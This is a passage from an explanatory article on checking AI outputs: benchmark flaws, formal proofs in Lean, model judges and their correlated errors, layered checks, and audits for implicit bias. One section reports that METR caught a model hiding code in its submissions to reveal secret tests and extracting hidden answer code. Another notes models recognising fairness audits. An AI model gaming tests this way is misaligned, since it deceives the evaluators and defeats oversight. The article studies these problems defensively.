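These flaws remained after an earlier review in which three experts checked every problem. Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, the flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that relied only on the descriptions would therefore be unlikely to score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

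Some models passed flawed tests by reproducing answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its working text mentioned a parameter required by the hidden tests, which it had apparently learned from the published software. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. The benchmark can therefore accept a memorized program as well as reject a correct one.

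OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models passed 80.3% of the problems, so they must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the problems, engineers most often chose weak tests, which accept an incomplete repair, as the main fault. OpenAI's automated reviewers, which used AI agents to investigate the same problems, identified weak tests as the main fault in only 4.1%.

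Overly strict tests do somewhat less harm in a generate-and-test loop than in a benchmark, because the model can use failure messages to fix its program. If a message shows that `get_annotation` is missing, the model can add a function with that name. Without such a message, a test that demands an unstated detail may reject a correct approach in every attempt. Rejecting right answers also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example with a 20% success rate, a verifier that rejected half of the right answers at random would reduce that share from 83% to 71%. Weak tests are more dangerous in a loop than in a benchmark, because the model can keep changing its program until a wrong version passes.

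### When the model attacks the test

A capable agent may look for the answers instead of solving the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

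METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

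| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no way to cheat. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

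In a product, an undetected exploit looks just like a success, so the scaffold would deliver the program and stop. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the tests and expected answers where the agent can't read or change them, using the same permissions and sandboxes that protect files. Protecting the tests matters even more when developers use test results as a training reward.

### OpenAI's mathematics with and without formal proofs

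It is much harder to get a false result past a proof assistant. In Lean, the one most widely used for recent AI results, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unlike a set of tests, a proof about the prime function can cover every number.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

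For those results, a reader who accepts the formal statement doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. People have to check the other 58% for errors, and OpenAI warned that some of these results might be faulty. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the release to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

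A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Press reports don't specify whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, so the withdrawals don't show how much more reliable the formalised results are.

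The many unsolved problems also affect how far readers should trust the unformalised results. If OpenAI had made one attempt at each of 4,000 problems, and an informal check had accepted every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones, only about 181 of 372 accepted proofs would be correct. The 5% is invented and the real check may be far better, but readers can't judge this without knowing how it performed on the failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

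Coverage also seems to vary between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI's earlier release, in August, included Lean proofs for all ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

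Without a formal proof, experts can take days to establish whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers, experts began to question some solutions that had looked credible. Formal checking can be relatively quick. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

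### Proving something other than what was meant

A test or proof establishes only what someone has formally stated, which may differ from what people wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that whenever a function that checks for primes returns "prime", the number is prime. A function that always returns "not prime" satisfies this, because it never returns "prime". Lean would accept the proof, but the function would be useless. The developer should have asked for a proof that the function returns "prime" for every prime and for no other number.

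In mathematics, the formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 is true, but the written proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, whereas the wrong factors give −1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would think that her written argument was sound.

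Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a solution by derivatives of the input up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs five extra orders, so it is weaker than the lemma. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

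Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on the main theorem, but anyone who wants to use the lemma still has to check it by hand.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This worst-case result doesn't show how often a good translator fails on ordinary papers.

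A person has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. A program can help by searching for Lean's keyword `sorry`, which marks a missing step, and for added axioms that assume what the proof should establish. If readers also want to trust the written argument, someone has to compare it with the formal proof step by step.

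## Models judging models, and several checks in combination

Tests and proofs need a criterion that a program can apply, and there is no such criterion for whether a letter explains a test result clearly or whether a summary leaves out the most important point. People can judge these things, but they can't read a million outputs a day, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge's verdict is itself an automatic output, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

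### Rubrics and pairwise comparisons

Suppose the hospital's assistant has drafted a letter asking a patient to repeat a blood test. To judge it against a rubric, the scaffold gives a second model the task, the draft, and criteria such as "names the test" and "does not suggest a diagnosis". The judge writes a short explanation and a mark for each criterion, and the scaffold computes the total. In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two drafts and picks the better one. Nobody has to define what separates a 3 from a 4, but the comparison only ranks the drafts, and both may be unfit to send.

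How often language models agree with human markers varies widely by task. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast commercial models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models agreed with teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of rubric items for chemistry answers, and with the majority of raters on 70% to 80% of items for health advice. On essays by language learners, they chose the same level as the raters only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. For one set of chatbot replies, a rule that ignored the reply was right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three models. Some of these disagreements probably come from gaps in the rubric, since human raters may follow conventions it doesn't state.

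### Order, length and tone

A judge's verdict can also change with features that have nothing to do with quality. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed pairs of answers to seven language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, and then altered one feature at a time. They also sent each original prompt twice, because some verdicts change by chance. Their measure of bias is

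E = (share of verdicts that change after the alteration) − (share that change on repetition)

If swapping the two answers changes 14% of verdicts and simply asking again changes 8%, the bias is 6 points.

Swapping the answers revealed an order bias of 37 and 21 points in the two older judges but at most 6 in the five newer ones, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The problem remains in decision models such as Jev, which return only probabilities. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had an order bias, of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. A scaffold can remove this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, which doubles the number of queries.

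Model judges' preference for long answers has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges marked it down, even when the padded answer was better. Earlier tests usually padded only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding would have looked unbiased. Judges that assess images as well as text may differ, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that they are more sensitive to length than to order and that some strongly favour long answers.

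Tone had the largest effect on the decision models. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The newer language models also showed this bias. But some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because the judges had instructions to assess quality and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

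A judge's pairwise preferences also depend on which answers are paired. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that this dependence decreases substantially if the judge first writes a rubric for the question and applies it to every pair.

### Preference for its own text

Several studies have found that judges favour text they wrote. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. A judge may also be unsure about any answer to a question it can't solve, including its own. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of matched ability for comparison, self-preference on a set of maths problems shrank by 99% on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant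 for seven of eleven models.

Another possible cause is familiarity, since a model's own text is highly predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs, clearly for code and barely for health advice. Some judges show no self-preference overall. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 overrated the accuracy of its own tool calls by 1.2 percentage points, which was within the range of its errors when judging four other models. The bias seems real but smaller than early reports suggested, and a developer can reduce the risk by using a judge from another company.

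### Agreement on wrong answers

A judge with no preference for its own text can still share the generator's mistakes. If both models believe that 91 is prime, the judge will pass the claim. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

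| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that unrelated models will also pick the same wrong option if it looks far more plausible than the rest. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline for this kind of agreement. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that shares the error will pass it.

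Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after allowing for other features. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 13 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The researchers also used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones.

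Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in more recent models acting as judges. They gave the judges pairs of answers with a known preference. With only two options, judges that are both wrong always agree, so the useful measure is the correlation ρ between their errors. From it they calculate an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

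which is n if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table gives results on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | ρ | n_eff | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

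GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six frontier models, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models, so using different companies' models did not make errors more independent here. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear effect of model family when 15 small models estimated quantities.

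The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. It is low partly because their error rates differ. If one judge is wrong 11% of the time and the other 34%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge repeats every error of the stronger. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so the weak judges do fail on different cases. Adding the five small open judges to the six frontier judges raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the pairs in the table, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons. On the pairs in the table, though, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3%.

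Model judges can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and readers often disagree on these questions, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

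Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from some questions being hard for everyone. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which had models interpret a teammate in a card game, attributes most of the shared error to difficulty and finds that mixing models doesn't remove that error. Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree, while the card-game study measures it by fitting a statistical model to the models' errors. A question that people find easy and models find hard counts as difficult only by the second measure, and a human reviewer would help most on such questions.

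### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad outputs, and the scaffold rejects an output if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, the share of bad outputs that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a type of error that none of them can recognise. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this situation. A share π of bad outputs defeats every check, and each check misses any other bad output independently with probability a. Together, n checks miss

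π + (1 − π)aⁿ

We set π to 0.02, a fifth of each check's 10% miss rate. To keep that overall rate at 10%, 0.02 + 0.98a must equal 0.1, so a ≈ 0.082. Three checks then miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%, which is about 20 times the rate for independent checks. The last column assumes that each check raises false alarms independently at a rate of 1%.

| Checks | Bad outputs missed, independent errors | Bad outputs missed, one fifth shared | Good outputs rejected |
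|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 4.9% |

The second check is well worth adding, but the fourth and fifth catch almost no additional bad outputs and still reject more good ones. Out of a million outputs, 10,000 of them bad, three checks would let through 205 bad outputs, not 10, and reject about 29,400 good ones. If the checks tend to reject the same good outputs, the number of good outputs lost grows more slowly as checks are added.

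A scaffold could instead reject an output only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, false alarms drop to about 0.03%, but misses rise to 2.8%. With the shared cause, misses rise to 3.9%. As with a classifier's threshold, the choice of rule depends on how much harm a miss would do.

The correlation between any two checks in this example is only 0.18, but Chen proves that such pairwise figures can't determine how often three or more checks fail together. With the same miss rates and the same overlap between each pair, the share that all three miss could be anything from 0 to 2.65%.

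Chen also measured joint failures directly, for models answering questions. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). When 79 science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each correctly, but when the answer options were removed, every model failed on 10 of them. A panel of five model judges graded the free answers, so errors shared by the judges could have affected that count.

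Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested single judges and committees of judges on 492 database queries written by six open models. They ran each query on ten databases to establish whether it was right. A committee approved a query only if all its judges did. Some single judges approved nearly all the right queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three also approved nearly all the right queries, but they still approved somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. Three independent judges that each approved 60% of wrong queries would together approve only 22%. Committees of four or five approved far fewer wrong queries but also rejected many more right ones.

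### Cheap redundant judges

Using several similar judges can still make sense, mainly because they can be very cheap. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a thousand judgements cost between 2 and 20 cents with decision models, and between 31 cents and $7.28 with the language models from 2026. Repeated judgements also average out random changes in a judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it received the same prompt again.

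*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that combining three weak judges of debate speeches improved their ratings by about 5 points, while combining strong judges had no effect. Chen found that a group of different models with similar accuracy beat repeated samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. When the models differed in accuracy, majority votes usually did worse than the best model in the group, because the weaker models outvoted it.

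A panel of judges is often little more accurate than its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small judges scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Having the judges debate lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.3 points compared with the strongest participant. Kohli's panel of nine judges beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset but trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. More sophisticated weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of what the panels lost through shared errors.

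A cheap judge can also pass its uncertain cases to an expensive one, as in the classifier cascade, but this improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Cascades that began with Jev saved money, but because of these shared errors they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds.

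Choosing a panel's judges carefully helps somewhat. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate, more distinctive ones raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A panel of the top-ranked models is therefore a poor default, though the gain in accuracy from changing it is small.

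### Checks that differ in kind

Suppose the hospital's letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, but one that is plausible for many patients. Ten judges that read only the letter will probably all pass it, because nothing in the text is wrong on its face. To catch the error, the hospital needs a check that differs from the judges in at least one of three ways:

- **Other data.** A program can compare the dose with the patient's file. Giving the file to one of the judges may work too, since the judges then no longer depend on the same input.
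- **Another signal.** A probe reads the model's activations, a test runs the code, and a nurse may remember that the patient's doctor changed the dose yesterday. The nurse can catch the error even if the file is out of date.
- **Another criterion.** A rule that every dose above a set limit needs a pharmacist's signature doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the letter.

Checks can look different and still share a cause of failure. If a developer trains a probe on a judge's verdicts, the probe learns to pass what the judge passes. A program and a judge that both rely on the same outdated file will accept the same wrong dose. People also share errors, though apparently fewer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human reviewer loses this advantage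 by approving everything out of habit, as many of Anthropic's testers did with planted commands.

A developer can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by running every check on the same set of known bad outputs and counting those that pass them all. If she instead tests each check on a different set and multiplies the miss rates, she assumes that the checks' misses are independent, which is what she needs to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of bad outputs get through, she needs to test about 3,000 and have every one caught by at least one check. Any that get through are the best guide to what the next check should examine.

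## Biases that appear only across many outputs

Suppose an assistant suggests that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. One such suggestion is unobjectionable, since Ben may know more about management. But if the assistant divides the topics this way in 90 of 100 cases where the two people differ only in their names, it is sorting people by gender. A classifier that screens outputs one at a time would pass all 100, because the bias is visible only across many outputs. This kind of bias is the closest parallel in language models to implicit bias, which people also find hard to notice or control.

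### Word associations in models that deny bias

GPT-4 appeared nearly unbiased on standard tests of social bias. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that lacked the necessary information. One such question was which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job.

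Bai and colleagues then tested for bias indirectly. Psychologists measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words when two categories, such as "Black" and "bad", share a key. Response times mean little for a language model, so the new test counts word pairings instead. The model is given a list of words in random order and asked to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each.

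In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven humanities subjects and seven sciences. It wrote "girl" after five of the humanities and two of the sciences, and "boy" after the rest. The score adds the share of "girl" words that are humanities to the share of "boy" words that are sciences, then subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means a complete reversal. Given eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, GPT-4 paired all the pleasant ones with "white" and all the unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

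Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, and found biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes, including one in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to have higher scores. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender".

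### From associations to decisions

Biased word pairings harm nobody unless the model also makes biased decisions. In Bai and colleagues' second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a role. If the roles don't depend on group, about half of the assignments should fit the stereotype. GPT-4 more often recommended candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for a secretary's job and candidates with White names for an executive's job. Across the eight models, decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word pairings were.

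The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists. GPT-4 also mostly failed to find the bias when asked to check its own answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT did point out the bias in its word pairings after a follow-up prompt. But a reviewer can see the pattern in a single word list because it contains more than a dozen choices, while hiring decisions usually arrive one at a time.

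Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt to measure how well associations predict decisions. Each additional point on the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance of such a decision to about 73%. This probably overstates how well a separate word test would predict a real decision, because GPT-4's word pairings were still in its context when it made the decision, and the decisions used the same themes as the word lists.

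The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time, but it didn't disappear. In 91% of cases GPT-4 agreed that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for humanities. It accepted an unfavourable role for members of marginalised groups in 85% of cases, but for other people in only 59%.

### Objections to calling it bias

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that such results should not be surprising. A model learns a vast number of correlations from its training text, and later training mainly changes how it responds to prompts like those used in that training. Researchers can therefore nearly always find prompts that reveal an unwanted correlation, and the size of the effect depends on which prompts they choose.

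Some correlations are also worth keeping. Jessica expects that more women than men do yoga, and a model without this association would know less about the world. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Jessica recommends focusing on tasks that people will really give to models, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the results with how humans do them.

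This seems right for anyone deciding whether to deploy a model. A high word score is a reason to test decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions are unfair. The objection is weaker against the decision test, where the assistant gives Julia the wedding workshop without any evidence about her.

### Alignment training and the word "black"

Companies train their models to follow instructions and avoid harmful statements, a process called alignment. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects racial bias by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons, and implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the statements and make about 50% of the pairings in the stereotyped direction.

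| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, prompt indicates colour | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Alignment nearly removed the explicit bias but increased the implicit bias. The last two rows suggest why. The aligned model treated "black" much as it did when the prompt indicated a colour, but when names made race clear, it linked the negative words to the Black names less than half the time.

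Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this shifted the answer towards colour, while the unaligned model leaned slightly towards race. They propose that alignment teaches the model to be careful about race, but that this has no effect when the model doesn't represent the word as racial.

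Making the model more aware of race should then reduce the bias. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the early layers on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and explicit bias also fell. But the share of responses that failed to give an answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, and to 16.8% when they fine-tuned all the layers.

However, if the model interprets "black" as a colour, pairing it with "agony" may be little indication of how it would treat a Black person. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, which is a defensible standard for text that people will read. But the result with names gives no reason to expect this model to reject Black applicants. The study is better evidence that developers can learn little about ambiguous cases from whether a model passes explicit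 tests, and it covers only one family of models and one pair of words.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning can let a model identify what a word list is about before filling it in. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word test with and without reasoning on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each. The table gives the average scores.

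| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, and o3 for reasoning | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the scores by more than two thirds in the first two rows and had no clear effect in the others. The Claude result is the most convincing because the OpenAI comparison uses two different models. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones prompted it to think step by step.

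Apsel and Jones also tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to disrupt learned associations in general. They suggest that it may bring in values that the companies trained into the models. Reasoning also made almost no difference to associations with skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation.

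A developer can easily switch on reasoning, but she should measure its effect on her own model and task. Apsel and Jones warn that a reasoning model may have improved only on this test.

Bias can also remain inside the network when the output looks fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified a direction in the activations of three small models that separates expert users from novices. Mentioning the user's race or gender shifted the activations along this direction but hardly changed the difficulty of the models' answers. In a hiring task, pushing Gemma 2 2B's activations along the direction raised the share of applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. But the groups that scored highest on the direction differed between models, so a developer would still have to test the models' decisions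 directly.

### Changing only the name

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes research on reducing this kind of bias as limited. The external remedies mostly come from experience with human decisions. The first is the paired audit, in which an auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a cue to the applicant's group. Economists have long done this with employers. In a 2004 experiment, résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with typically Black names.

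Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each, based on real job advertisements, and asked whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The gap in callbacks is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

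Only the pairs with different answers matter for deciding whether this could be chance. McNemar's test calculates

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

and without a real bias this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A comparable experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B, though the two smallest of these gaps are no longer significant after correction for testing many models. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black applicants would miss most of these gaps.

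*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. About two of its 36 planned comparisons would look significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction. Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was too small to pass the correction. The audit could have missed small gaps in the lending and triage rankings.

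Models may also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under different names, the models tied them every time. The models later described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and balance it across groups. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests.

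In these rankings, applicants gained about 0.11 positions just from being listed first, an effect at least as large as any difference between groups. A scaffold can shuffle the order so that nobody benefits consistently.

A name is also a weak cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, so a model that shows no bias when only names are changed may still treat applicants differently because of how they write.

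### How many cases an audit needs

If an auditor compares two separate groups of applicants, the number she needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so an audit of a fair system would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means a miss rate of 20% for a gap of this size. For rates of 45% and 50%, the formula gives

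n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The auditor therefore needs about 1,600 cases per group, or 3,200 decisions.

| Selection rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 47.5% and 50% | 6,270 |
| 49% and 50% | 39,240 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A company that screens 300 applicants a year could discriminate by five points for a decade without having enough records to prove it. The company would also have to allow for differences in real applicants' qualifications.

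Paired audits need far fewer cases because the two applications in a pair have the same qualifications. If the model gives different answers in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap with the same error rates. A developer can generate the pairs before any real person applies. But the paired applications must match. In one side test, Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent gap of 0.32 rating points, which shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for differences between the two groups' applications.

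### Removing the cue

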